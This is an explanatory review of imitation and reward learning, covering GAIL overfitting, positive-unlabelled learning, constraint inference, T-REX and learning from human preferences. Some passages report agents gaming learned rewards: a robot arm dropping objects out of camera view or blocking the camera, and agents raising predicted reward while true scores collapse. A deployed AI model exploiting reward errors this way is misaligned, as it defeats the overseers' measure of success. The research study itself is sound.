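GAIL gives all of the agent's attempts the label 0, including the successful ones. Once a robot arm reliably lifts an object, the discriminator can no longer tell the arm's attempts from the expert's by whether the object leaves the table. It can reduce its loss only by finding some other difference, such as the lighting or the shape of a background object. The arm then gets a low reward whether or not it lifts anything.

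Other researchers had already tried to make such details harder for the discriminator to use by limiting its size, restricting the information that reached it, or randomly cropping and recolouring its images. Xu and Denil argued that the underlying fault was labelling all the arm's attempts as negative. If the discriminator could learn to separate successes from failures, the arm's good lifts would serve as extra positive examples, but nobody has labelled which attempts succeeded.

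### Estimating the loss on failures without labelled failures

PU learning gets around this with some algebra. Let q(x) be the classifier's estimate of the probability that x is a success. Write R⁺ for the average of −log q(x), the loss from labelling examples as successes, and R⁻ for the average of −log(1 − q(x)), the loss from labelling them as failures. Let P be the successes, N the failures and U the unlabelled pool. With labels for everything, the classifier would minimise

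risk = η R⁺(P) + (1 − η) R⁻(N)

where η is the class prior, the share of the pool that is successful. The learner has no set N. But the pool consists of successes and failures in the proportions η and 1 − η, so

R⁻(U) = η R⁻(P) + (1 − η) R⁻(N)

and therefore

(1 − η) R⁻(N) = R⁻(U) − η R⁻(P)

The learner can compute the right-hand side from the pool and the demonstrations. It labels the whole pool as failures, then subtracts the part of the loss that must have come from successes.

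Suppose 40 per cent of the pool is successful, and a good classifier gives successes a q of about 0.86 and failures a q of about 0.10. Labelling everything in the pool as a failure then produces a loss of about 2.0 for each success and 0.1 for each failure, so the average loss on the pool is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.86. Subtracting the successes' contribution, 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.80, leaves the failures' contribution of 0.06. GAIL does not subtract the successes' contribution, so 93 per cent of its loss on the pool comes from penalising the classifier for recognising successes.

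If the designer wrongly assumes that η is 0.5, the subtraction gives 0.86 − 1.00 = −0.14, which is impossible for an average loss that can't be negative. A wrong η is not the only cause. A flexible network can memorise the demonstrations and become so confident about them that R⁻(P) grows far beyond the loss on the pool's own successes. The estimate then falls without limit, and training rewards the network for memorising even more. Xu and Denil therefore use a correction by Kiryo and colleagues (2017), which stops the estimate from falling below a limit:

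risk = η R⁺(P) + max(−β, R⁻(U) − η R⁻(P))

β is zero or a small positive number, which allows for chance variation in small batches of data. With β at zero, the correction clips −0.14 to 0. When the estimate falls below the limit, the algorithm also takes a training step in the opposite direction to raise it again. (The 2019 preprint also writes this objective out in logarithms, but appears to swap the expert's and the agent's data inside the correction. The version published in 2020 has them the right way round.)

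Assuming too small an η produces no such warning. At η = 0.2, the estimate is 0.86 − 0.40 = 0.46, nearly eight times the true value of 0.06, and training reduces this estimate by lowering the scores of successes.

The four routes show what the formula changes and what it leaves alone. Suppose for the moment that the driver takes A and B equally often. As before, p(x) is the frequency of a route in the demonstrations and g(x) its frequency among the agent's trips. GAIL's best discriminator gives q = p/(p + g). Minimising the PU risk instead gives

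q(x) = η p(x) / g(x)

which is the true probability that a trip along x in the pool is a success, provided that η is right and the demonstrations are typical of the pool's successes. The table shows the score of A and B as the agent improves. C and D score zero whenever the agent takes them.

| Agent's behaviour | True η | GAIL | PU, correct η | PU, η fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks routes at random | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
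| Takes A or B on 90% of trips | 0.9 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Always takes A or B | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

Good routes keep a score of 1 however good the agent becomes if η is correct, but their score falls almost to GAIL's if η is fixed. The PU and GAIL formulas both depend only on the ratio p/g, so with unlimited data they rank behaviour in the same order. The case for PU learning therefore depends on how flexible networks learn from a small number of demonstrations, which only experiments can settle.

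### Walking, lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil used three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk forward, lifting a banana-shaped object from a tray with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one with a robot arm. The discriminators took camera images as input. The demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward, which Xu and Denil did not give to the learners. They used 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking, and ran each method five times per task.

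The experiments compared the original GAIL, GAIL with heavy random distortion of the images, and PU versions with and without the non-negative correction. On the walking task, all of them came close to the expert. On lifting, the original GAIL overfitted from the start and the arm failed to learn. The corrected PU version came close to the expert and learned much faster than GAIL with distorted images. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. Neither GAIL nor the corrected PU version matched the expert on this task, but the PU version's best performance was far above GAIL's.

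They also measured the overfitting directly on the lifting task. GAIL's discriminator kept classifying its training demonstrations as successes, but as training continued it accepted fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations by the same expert. The PU discriminator accepted all the held-out demonstrations throughout. Both discriminators rejected nearly all of a set of known failures. This is good evidence for Xu and Denil's explanation, because the held-out demonstrations were as good as the others and differed only in not being in the training set.

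In a harder test, the other objects in the tray were cubes in the demonstrations but longer blocks when the arm practised. A discriminator could then perfectly separate the expert's attempts from the arm's using only these irrelevant objects. The PU versions again did better than those that treated the arm's behaviour as negative.

Xu and Denil made more modest claims in the published version of their paper than in the 2019 preprint. They first wrote that the change "largely eliminates the overfitting problem", but later acknowledged that some overfitting remains and that performance on the two arm tasks eventually levels off and declines.

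The other half of Xu and Denil's experiments examines the opposite error, where a reward model predicts too much reward for behaviour that nobody has scored. They trained reward models on trajectories annotated with the true reward, then had agents maximise the predicted reward. In lifting, the arm learned to drop the object while the gripper was out of the camera's view, and the model still predicted a high reward there. In stacking, it learned to block the camera's view of the objects.

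The remedy was a second classifier that predicts whether the reward model is reliable in a given state. It treats the annotated states as positive and the agent's own states as unlabelled, and the predicted reward is set to zero wherever the classifier's output is 0.5 or less. With this classifier, the arm lifted about as well as one trained on the true reward and learned to stack optimally. A version that treated the agent's states as negative improved at first and then deteriorated.

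Resetting the reward of unexamined behaviour to zero adds the caution that preference pairs lack, but it requires rewards that are never negative. In the earlier example, where judges compared A with B and A with C, C ended up with a reward of −0.67 and the unexamined D with 0. Resetting D to zero would change nothing, and a planner would still choose D over C.

### Choosing the class prior

On the lifting task, Xu and Denil tried different values of η. The discriminator classified everything as a failure when η was low and as a success when it was high. At 0.5 it classified both the held-out demonstrations and the known failures correctly, and the arm performed best. They say the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations, and they found theirs by searching.

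Such a search requires a way to tell which resulting policy is best. A simulator provides the true reward, but a designer who has only demonstrations would need someone to judge the policies, which is the kind of labelling that PU learning was supposed to avoid. Xu and Denil say their gains come "without introducing any additional assumptions", which is hard to reconcile with a derivation that takes η as known.

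Xu and Denil also report that the share of the arm's stored attempts that the discriminator classified as successes matched η by the end of training. This is weak evidence that η was right. In the ideal case, averaging η p(x)/g(x) over the pool gives η, whatever value the designer chose, so the loss pushes the share towards η even if the true share of successes is much higher or lower.

Xu and Denil recognise that η should rise as the agent improves, but they keep it fixed. The table above shows how a fixed value could bring back GAIL's problem late in training, though in practice the pool also contains old attempts, so its true η rises more slowly than the agent's current success rate. Keeping η fixed may partly explain the eventual decline. Their own hypothesis is more general: the correction works for a fixed dataset with the right η but may not fully carry over to one that keeps changing.

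Researchers can try to estimate η instead. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes an earlier method, vaguely pairwise imitation learning, that estimates the share of expert behaviour in its data and uses the estimate to rewrite a GAIL-style loss. The method needs an annotator to say which of two demonstrations is better whenever they differ substantially in quality. Researchers can also avoid guessing η by labelling the mixed data first. *MisoDICE* (Bui and Mai, 2025) uses a large language model and preference-based learning to label trajectories from teams of agents, so its results depend on the quality of those labels.

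### When the demonstrations are not typical successes

Subtracting η R⁻(P) uses the demonstrations in place of the pool's successes. This is valid only if the two have the same average loss, which generally requires the demonstrations to be a representative sample of all the ways to succeed.

The driver who only takes A violates this condition. If the agent picks routes at random, half its trips are successes, and half of those are along B. A learner with a separate score for each route cannot distinguish B from C or D, because all three are equally common in the pool and absent from the demonstrations. PU learning therefore leaves B tied with D, even if the designer sets η to its true value of 0.5.

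Estimating η from the data would not help. If the demonstrations were typical of successes, η p(x) could never exceed g(x), because successes along a route can't outnumber all trips along it. For A, p is 1 and g is 0.25, so the estimate of η would be at most 0.25. The learner would then classify A as the only successful route and miss B.

Shared features can keep B from being treated as bad, as they did in maximum-entropy IRL. Suppose the classifier's only input is whether a route follows main roads, as A and B do. Main-road routes make up all of the demonstrations and half of the pool, so their score is 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1, and B is correctly classified as positive. If the only input is instead the speed limit, which A shares with D, the same calculation gives D a score of 1 and B a score of 0. Both classifiers label half the pool as successful, as η requires. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the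 PU objective fixes roughly how many unlabelled examples count as positive, but that which ones do depends on the classifier's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others.

More demonstrations of A do not help either. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves that, even in the standard setting, a learner needs a minimum number of unlabelled examples no matter how many positive ones it has, and vice versa. Both minimums grow with the inverse square of the error the designer will accept, so halving that error requires about four times as many examples of each kind.

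### Learning from stored robot recordings

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) describes an experiment in which PU learning uses a fixed set of recordings, so the robot doesn't have to practise during training. The method learns a reward by contrasting demonstrations with unlabelled recordings, uses it to score all the recordings, and trains a policy on the scored recordings.

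The store contained 8,000 episodes for each of four simulated block-handling tasks, and about a quarter were successful. The researchers used between 161 and 298 of these successes as demonstrations. They put the remaining episodes in the unlabelled pool and discarded the true rewards. The table gives returns for two of the tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
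| Imitate the demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Imitate all recordings | 103 | 210 |
| Reward of 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward without PU learning | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward with PU learning | 214 | 257 |
| Learned reward that ignores how episodes begin | 224 | 178 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The third row applies the assumption that undemonstrated behaviour is bad in its simplest form. On the sliding task, it did much worse than imitating the demonstrations. Learning a reward recovered most of that shortfall even without PU learning, because the researchers distorted the images and trained the reward on only half of the unlabelled recordings, which made memorising harder. PU learning added another 41 points on sliding and 25 on stacking. Standard deviations across the three runs were 7 to 13 points, so these gains are probably real, although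 three runs is a small sample.

TRAIL, the method in the sixth row, penalises the reward model for distinguishing demonstrations from other recordings by their first ten frames, before the robot has done anything meaningful. This discourages the model from relying on irrelevant cues, without using η. TRAIL did slightly better than PU learning on sliding but much worse on stacking.

PU learning also performed well with poor data. The researchers doubled the pool of recordings for four other simulated tasks by adding recordings of weak policies. The resulting changes in PU learning's scores ranged from −27 to +10 per cent, and it still scored well above imitation of all the recordings.

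The researchers set η to 0.5 throughout, although only about a quarter of the episodes in the block-handling store were successful, so the method evidently tolerates some error in η. The experiment met the condition about typical demonstrations by design. The researchers picked the demonstrations at random from the successful episodes, so the pool contained the same kinds of success. They didn't test demonstrations by a person, which may look quite different from a robot's own successes.

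### Inferring hidden rules

A learner that is given the reward has another source of evidence about bad behaviour. Suppose it is given every route's travel time, and route D is ten minutes faster than route A. A driver who wants to arrive quickly but still takes A probably has a reason to avoid D, such as a rule against using it. Route B takes as long as A, so choosing A over B is no evidence against B. The inference about D fails if the driver has never heard of D.

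*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) turns this into an algorithm, PUCL. It trains a policy to maximise reward under the rules learned so far, and keeps the trajectories that earn more reward than the demonstrations. Each of these trajectories presumably breaks a rule somewhere, but most of its states may be harmless, so PUCL treats the states as unlabelled.

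PUCL doesn't use the subtraction formula, on the grounds that it is unrealistic to assume the policy and the demonstrator visit the permitted states in similar proportions. It instead marks a state as forbidden if it is further than a threshold from the nearest demonstrated states, then trains a classifier on the demonstrated and forbidden states. The threshold therefore sets how much the absence of a demonstration counts as evidence that a state is forbidden, and at zero the algorithm marks nearly every undemonstrated state as forbidden.

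The experiments with PUCL used simulated robots, with demonstrations from trained programs that had access to the true rules. In one task, PUCL had to infer a speed limit from 30 demonstrations. Its policy broke the limit on 3.5 per cent of steps, compared with 28 per cent for a maximum-entropy method that treats every state its policy visits as forbidden.

Low rates of rule-breaking don't show that the learned rules are accurate, however. In a task where an arm had to avoid tall cylinders, PUCL marked 94 per cent of the truly forbidden region as forbidden, but only 48 per cent of what it marked was truly forbidden, and the rest was false negatives. The arm broke the rules on fewer than one step in 200, partly because it avoided so much space it could have used.

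Choosing the threshold also raises the problem of the class prior again. For a simulated running robot with 18 measurements per state, the authors set the threshold by assuming that about 80 per cent of the states an unrestricted policy visits are forbidden, which amounts to assuming that η is at most about 0.2. They acknowledge that the choice can be difficult, but consider some such parameter generally unavoidable because infinitely many sets of rules fit the same demonstrations.

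Even accurate inferred rules may not transfer to a different system. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not only those where failure has already happened. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop is in such a state before it hits anything. These states depend on the car, so rules inferred from a car with poor brakes would forbid speeds that are safe for one with better brakes.

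### Later uses of unlabelled data

Later work has applied the corrected PU loss to other parts of reinforcement learning. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) uses it to learn which goals a robot can reach from a given state. Any state that occurs later in a recording was reachable from the earlier ones, so these pairs serve as positive examples without human judgement. Randomly paired states and goals are the unlabelled examples. Treating them as negative would penalise reachable goals that lie in a different recording. The largest performance gain over the baseline, across six simulated tasks, was nearly 50 per cent.

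The successes in Yang and Pajarinen's pool also differ from the known positives, because many link separate recordings. But the classifier's only input is an estimate of how many steps it would take to reach the goal, which is similar for both groups, so the designer has good reason to expect the classifier to generalise correctly.

Zhang and Guo (2024), in *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, apply the loss to skills, which are short sequences of actions. They treat the expert's skills as positive and those of a barely trained agent as unlabelled, again with η at 0.5. Their method beat one that learns skills from expert data alone, over five runs in each of four simulated environments. This shows that the extra data help, but not that PU learning is the reason, because the other method had no access to those data and Zhang and Guo did not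 test a version that treats them as negative.

The older assumption still appears in recent work. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents the discriminator as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a method that infers forbidden states by separating the learned policy's states from the expert's as sharply as possible. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), the learner keeps the estimated value of actions in undemonstrated states below that of demonstrated behaviour, on average. The stated aim is to keep undemonstrated trajectories improbable, which is reasonable when mistakes are dangerous, but choosing to be cautious does not show that the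 undemonstrated behaviour is bad.

### Simulated experts and human demonstrators

Most of these experiments measure success by the trained policy's return in the environment where it learned. The reward under which only A is good would pass that test. Xu and Denil's held-out demonstrations don't test B either, because they came from the same expert as the training demonstrations. Accepting them is like recognising further trips along A. A better test would check whether the discriminator accepts successes by a second expert with a different technique.

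An expert policy trained on the true reward is also optimised for exactly what the experimenter later measures, and its mistakes come from imperfect training. Unlike the policy, people leave out methods they have never heard of and demonstrations that seem too obvious to record, which affects which successes are missing from the data. PU learning cannot correct for this unless someone describes how the missing successes differ from the recorded ones.

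When people judge success, it may also be unclear what η refers to. In the simulated block-handling tasks, an episode counted as successful if the task was complete for at least half of its steps. But two people watching a robot clear a table may disagree about which attempts were good enough, and each standard implies a different share of successes.

*Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) comes closer to these conditions, with a human teacher who corrects a robot as it works. The method treats the robot's uncorrected actions as unlabelled, because an action may be poor even if the teacher doesn't intervene. Later versions of the policy, which have learned from more corrections, propose new actions for the old recordings. The method keeps a proposal only if these versions largely agree. Since they may all share the same error, it trains the robot towards a region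 around the proposed action instead of the exact action.

This raised the success rate of a real tomato-picking robot from 40 to 80 per cent with the same human feedback. The result shows that recordings nobody has judged can be useful when a person also supplies corrections. It doesn't show whether a learner can score undemonstrated behaviour correctly, because the method learns actions and not a reward function.

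## Experiments that add failures, rankings or preferences

Researchers have also trained reward functions on behaviour that people have judged. The simplest judgement is labelling a whole trajectory as a failure. Ranking a set of demonstrations takes more work, and comparing clips of the agent throughout its training takes the most.

### Failed demonstrations

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended maximum causal entropy IRL, which looks for a policy with the same average features as the successful demonstrations. Their version also takes a set of failures and pushes the policy's features away from theirs. For each feature k, it defines the difference

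zₖ = μₖ(π) − μₖ(failures)

The optimiser gets credit for a large difference in either direction, less a penalty whose strength is λ. Solving this gives every feature a second weight, which the algorithm adds to the weight it learns from the successes:

second weight = [μₖ(π) − μₖ(failures)] / λ

If a feature appears more often in the failures than under the learner's current policy, it gets a negative second weight, so the next policy avoids it more.

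Failed demonstrations are rarely wrong in every respect. A driver who crashes at the end of a trip may have driven well until then. This method strictly requires the learner to match the successes, and treats differing from the failures only as a goal, so the successes take priority where the two conflict.

Suppose someone adds a single trip along D, labeled a failure, to the ten trips along A. With one reward per route, the same penalty as before on the ordinary weights, and λ equal to 1, the learned rewards are 2.24 for A, −0.50 for B and C, and −1.24 for D. If A is closed, a planner now chooses between B and C and gets 0.5 on average, compared with −1.33 without the label. B is still a false negative, because no demonstration or label covers it.

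Shiarlis and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. In one scenario, the failures came from a program that steered towards the obstacle. In another, that program also steered towards the target, so its failures included some good behaviour. In a third, the successful demonstrator's reward depended only on the target, and only the failures contained any information about the obstacle. Across 20 runs of each scenario, the method earned more of the successful demonstrator's reward than ordinary IRL did. In the first scenario, it did so even when the successful demonstrations began from as many as 2,000 starting states and the failed ones from only five.

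The failures seem to have helped because they led IRL to give the obstacle and its surroundings a low reward. Ordinary IRL produced a reward function that was flat around the obstacle.

The test with real data is harder to interpret. An expert drove a telepresence robot towards a person 47 times while avoiding someone else in a socially appropriate way. For safety, the researchers produced the 59 failures in a simulator, where they deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Nobody knew the true reward, so Shiarlis and colleagues fitted ordinary IRL to each dataset, treated the two learned rewards as the true ones, and generated new demonstrations from them. The method that also learns from failures again did better on the reward learned from the successes. But that reward came from positive demonstrations alone, so it may give too low a score to good behaviour that was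 not demonstrated, and the test would not reveal this error.

Lee, Choi and Oh (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, objected that a failed attempt does not show exactly what to avoid. They instead give each demonstrator a proficiency between −1 and +1. An expert has +1, and a demonstrator with −1 pursues the expert's reward function with its sign reversed. For two demonstrators with proficiencies l₁ and l₂, the model assumes that the correlation between their rewards is

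cos(π/2 × |l₁ − l₂|)

The correlation is 1 between two experts and −1 between an expert and a fully negative demonstrator. A demonstrator with a proficiency of 0 is uncorrelated with the expert and so provides no information about the expert's reward.

Lee and colleagues ran simulations on a grid of coloured objects, replacing some positive demonstrations with negative ones while keeping the total number fixed. The table shows how far the learned policy's value fell short of the optimum, averaged over eight runs.

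| Demonstrations | All positive | 10% negative | 30% negative | 50% negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 640 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Including a modest share of negatives helped when demonstrations were scarce, but the benefit had disappeared by 640 demonstrations. The results in the last column are erratic, so eight runs are probably too few to determine the best proportion of negatives. The form of the reward function mattered much more than adding negatives. With 160 demonstrations, adding negatives to maximum-margin planning, which uses a linear reward, reduced its shortfall from 32.6 to about 17. The Gaussian process, which can represent non-linear rewards, had a shortfall of 0.18 with positives alone.

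The negative demonstrations were also unusually informative. A Boltzmann-rational driver with the true rewards reversed would take D, the worst option, on 99 per cent of trips. People who fail at a task are usually trying to succeed, so their failures are unlikely to identify the worst option as clearly.

### Ranked demonstrations

An agent that surpasses its demonstrator has to do something the demonstrator did not do. A learner that scores all undemonstrated behaviour as worse rules this out. T-REX, the method introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), avoids the problem by using a ranking of the demonstrations, and it does not assume that even the best one is good.

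Suppose a robot runs 10, 20 and 30 metres in three recordings, and distance is the only feature. Without a ranking, maximum-entropy IRL matches the average of 20 metres, and the recordings are consistent with a demonstrator who wanted exactly that distance. A ranking that puts 30 first and 10 last rules this out and suggests that further is better. But a reward that peaks at 35 metres would fit the same ranking, so improving on the best demonstration depends on the reward model extrapolating correctly beyond 30 metres.

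T-REX trains a neural network to predict reward, using the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of clips from differently ranked demonstrations. It treats the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one, although a clip from a poor demonstration may be better than one from a good demonstration. Any strictly ranked pair rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, which would score both demonstrations equally. Reinforcement learning then trains an agent to maximise the predicted reward.

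The main experiment used 12 demonstrations per Atari game, recorded from partly trained agents and ranked by their true scores. Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of lives from the network. The table gives the best average score from three runs of each method.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
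| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. These scores are from 2019 and don't show what current systems can do. GAIL was also a weak baseline, since earlier work had found that similar methods fail on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations. The comparison with the demonstrations is more informative, although reporting the best of three runs makes T-REX look better than it would on average.

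Brown and colleagues compared the learned rewards with true scores on playthroughs much better than any demonstration. The two matched well in five games. In Pong, the network overfitted and gave high scores to long matches that neither side clearly won. In Q\*bert, the learned reward extrapolated poorly, yet the agent did very well by finding a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, that made an enemy jump off the edge. A high score under the true reward therefore does not prove that the learned reward is right.

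T-REX can learn from rankings that contain some errors. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in up to about 15 per cent of ranked pairs. When crowdworkers ranked the Atari demonstrations, their majority answers agreed with the true scores 63 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. With recordings of novice human players, it beat the best recording in three of five games, but those rankings came from the true scores.

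### Comparisons while the agent learns

Ranking demonstrations provides no information about what the agent does later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of the agent's own behaviour during training. They trained a reward model on the answers, trained the agent on that reward, and then asked people to compare clips of its new behaviour.

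*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to this procedure. The agent first imitated a human expert. An annotator then compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and could also answer that the two were equally good or impossible to compare. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons per game, and the shortest used about 1,100. In most experiments, a program answered using the true game score, so the researchers could run many more tests.

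With about 1,000 comparisons, combining preferences with demonstrations beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where an agent rarely reaches a reward by chance, so the annotator sees only clips of aimless wandering and has nothing useful to compare. With demonstrations, the agent reached parts of the game where comparisons were informative, and often a single recorded episode helped. In Enduro, demonstrations made performance worse, apparently because the expert played poorly.

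This experiment does not test preferences separately from the assumption that undemonstrated behaviour is bad. The reward model learned from comparisons, but the agent's training included a loss that pushed the value of the expert's actions above that of all other actions by a margin, as in maximum-margin planning. Brown and colleagues argue that this loss is why the agent often did significantly worse than its demonstrator despite thousands of comparisons.

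Human annotators were usually about as useful as the program, but clearly less useful in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model then gave high scores to those movements, and the agent repeated them without making progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also penalised the character's death, which the game's score does not. So part of the difference may reflect a reasonable human preference that the test counted as an error.

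### What people compare

Both Atari studies assume that annotators compare clips by their partial return, the sum of the rewards in each clip. Knox and colleagues tested this assumption against their regret model with people who knew the true reward. Crowdworkers learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, depending on the road surface. Coins added a dollar and roadblocks subtracted one. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After removing people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

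The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the answer people gave. The difference between the regret and partial return models is consistent but small, and neither predicts individual answers well. Partial return ignores how much a drive improves the van's position, but among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the drive that improved it more.

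Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from these preferences and computed the best policy for each. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often than the partial-return model. The choice of questions also mattered. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model, and without it that model produced policies worse than moving at random.

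The result supports modelling regret when people understand the task. The crowdworkers had just been taught how the grid worked and what everything cost, and the learner only had to find weights for six features. Annotators who misjudge what will happen next could violate the regret model's assumptions more seriously.

### Pairs without a judge

A program can also generate preference pairs. In some of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues paired clips of the agent's early behaviour with random clips of the expert and labelled the expert's clip as better. This added two pairs for each initial comparison without extra human labelling. The extra pairs helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent's early attempts were poor. They hurt in Breakout, where the human demonstrators had not used the effective tactic of sending the ball behind the wall.

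*DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent to collect up to four logs by chopping trees in Minecraft, using 25 human demonstrations and no human comparisons. Throughout training, every pair contained a clip of a demonstration and a clip of the agent, and the method always treated the demonstration as the preferred one.

We can see what these labels contain by applying the same procedure to the four routes. Suppose an agent picks routes at random, and the program compares 100 of its trips with demonstrations along route A. The last column shows how often a Boltzmann-rational judge would prefer the demonstration.

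| Agent's route | Pairs | Demonstration wins, automatic labels | Demonstration wins, judge (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| C | 25 | 25 | 18.3 |
| D | 25 | 25 | 24.9 |

The automatic labels are the same for B, C and D, and they rank the agent's trips along A below the driver's. These comparisons add no information because the program fixed their results in advance, so none could have gone the other way. As with the earlier pairs that nobody judged, the assumption that undemonstrated behaviour is bad remains, now expressed as preferences.

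The Minecraft results are consistent with this. SQIL, one of the baselines, applies the assumption directly by giving demonstrated behaviour a reward of 1 and the agent's own behaviour 0. DIP-RL collected all four logs in at least one episode and SQIL never did, but SQIL collected 13.8 per cent more logs per episode on average. Both did far better than an agent that learned from the true reward without demonstrations. The comparison covers one task, one starting location and apparently one training run per method, so it doesn't establish which is better. The results also don't suggest that the pair format itself removes the problem. An earlier Minecraft team also labelled pairs automatically, and found that the resulting reward signal did not significantly improve performance.

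Novoseller and colleagues suggest that their reward could still be high for good behaviour by the agent, because it varies continuously, whereas SQIL's is fixed at 0 or 1. This would again work only if the agent's good attempts shared features with the demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues also ranked recordings automatically by when a learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts are better. T-REX still learned useful rewards for the simulated robots. A related method, D-REX, creates a ranking by disturbing demonstrated trajectories, as *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. This relies on the assumption that disturbing good behaviour makes it worse, which seems safer than assuming that every alternative is worse. But that assumption doesn't cover a route like B, which is a different way of doing the task rather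 than a clumsy version of A.

### Cost, coverage and exploitation

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that human comparisons yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour. If each answer provides one bit and an annotator gives 300 an hour, the full Atari schedule takes about 23 hours per game. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Ranking 12 recordings for T-REX involved 66 pairs, or 396 answers at six per pair, though annotators had to watch much longer videos for each answer.

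Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, attributes the need for many comparisons to how little information each one provides, and proposes that robots ask the questions whose answers are expected to be most informative. In the four-route example, such a robot would gain little by continuing to ask about C and D once the answers were nearly certain. However, Ibarz and colleagues found that selecting clips by the reward model's uncertainty was no better than selecting them at random.

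The methods that need the least human effort leave the most behaviour unjudged. Staged failures cover only the mistakes that somebody thought to stage. A ranking covers only what the demonstrators did, and T-REX fixes its reward before the agent starts to learn, so nobody corrects the reward if the agent finds a way to exploit it. This may partly explain why T-REX scored zero in Hero.

Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. This did not work significantly better than learning the reward and the policy together in any game, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the agents earned increasing predicted reward while their true scores collapsed. The reward models had been accurate enough for the original agents' behaviour, but they gave inaccurate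 rewards for behaviour that the new agents discovered.

Continuing to collect comparisons largely prevented this. Once an agent began to exploit an error, its new behaviour appeared in the clips and annotators ranked it lower. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance while feedback continued, but persistent exploitation only after it had stopped.

The correction comes after the agent has behaved badly. If nobody has compared D with another route, a planner may take D when A and B are closed, and a judge would lower D's score only afterwards. That is acceptable in a video game or a simulator, but on a real road somebody would have to drive D first. Labelling one simulated trip along D as a failure would be easier and safer, provided someone already suspected that D was dangerous.

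### Recent combinations

Most recent work tries to combine demonstrations with judgements. *TROFI* (2025) applies T-REX's loss to a fixed dataset in which people have ranked only some of the trajectories. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a separate reward for each of several human values, then the weight a particular person gives each one. In one of their two simulated tests, which involves route choice on a network inspired by Shanghai's roads, the weights are hard to learn because the values are correlated. If the safest route is usually also the fastest, a driver's choice of that route reveals little about whether safety or speed matters more to them.

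Combining demonstrations with preferences can also give a reward model conflicting training signals. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2023 method, AILP, that trains one reward model on both GAIL's loss and a preference loss, and warns that the two may conflict. Suppose the demonstrations show A but not B, and a judge finds them equally good. GAIL's loss lowers B's score whenever the agent takes B, while the preference loss pulls the scores of A and B together. B's final score would depend on how the designer weighted the two losses.

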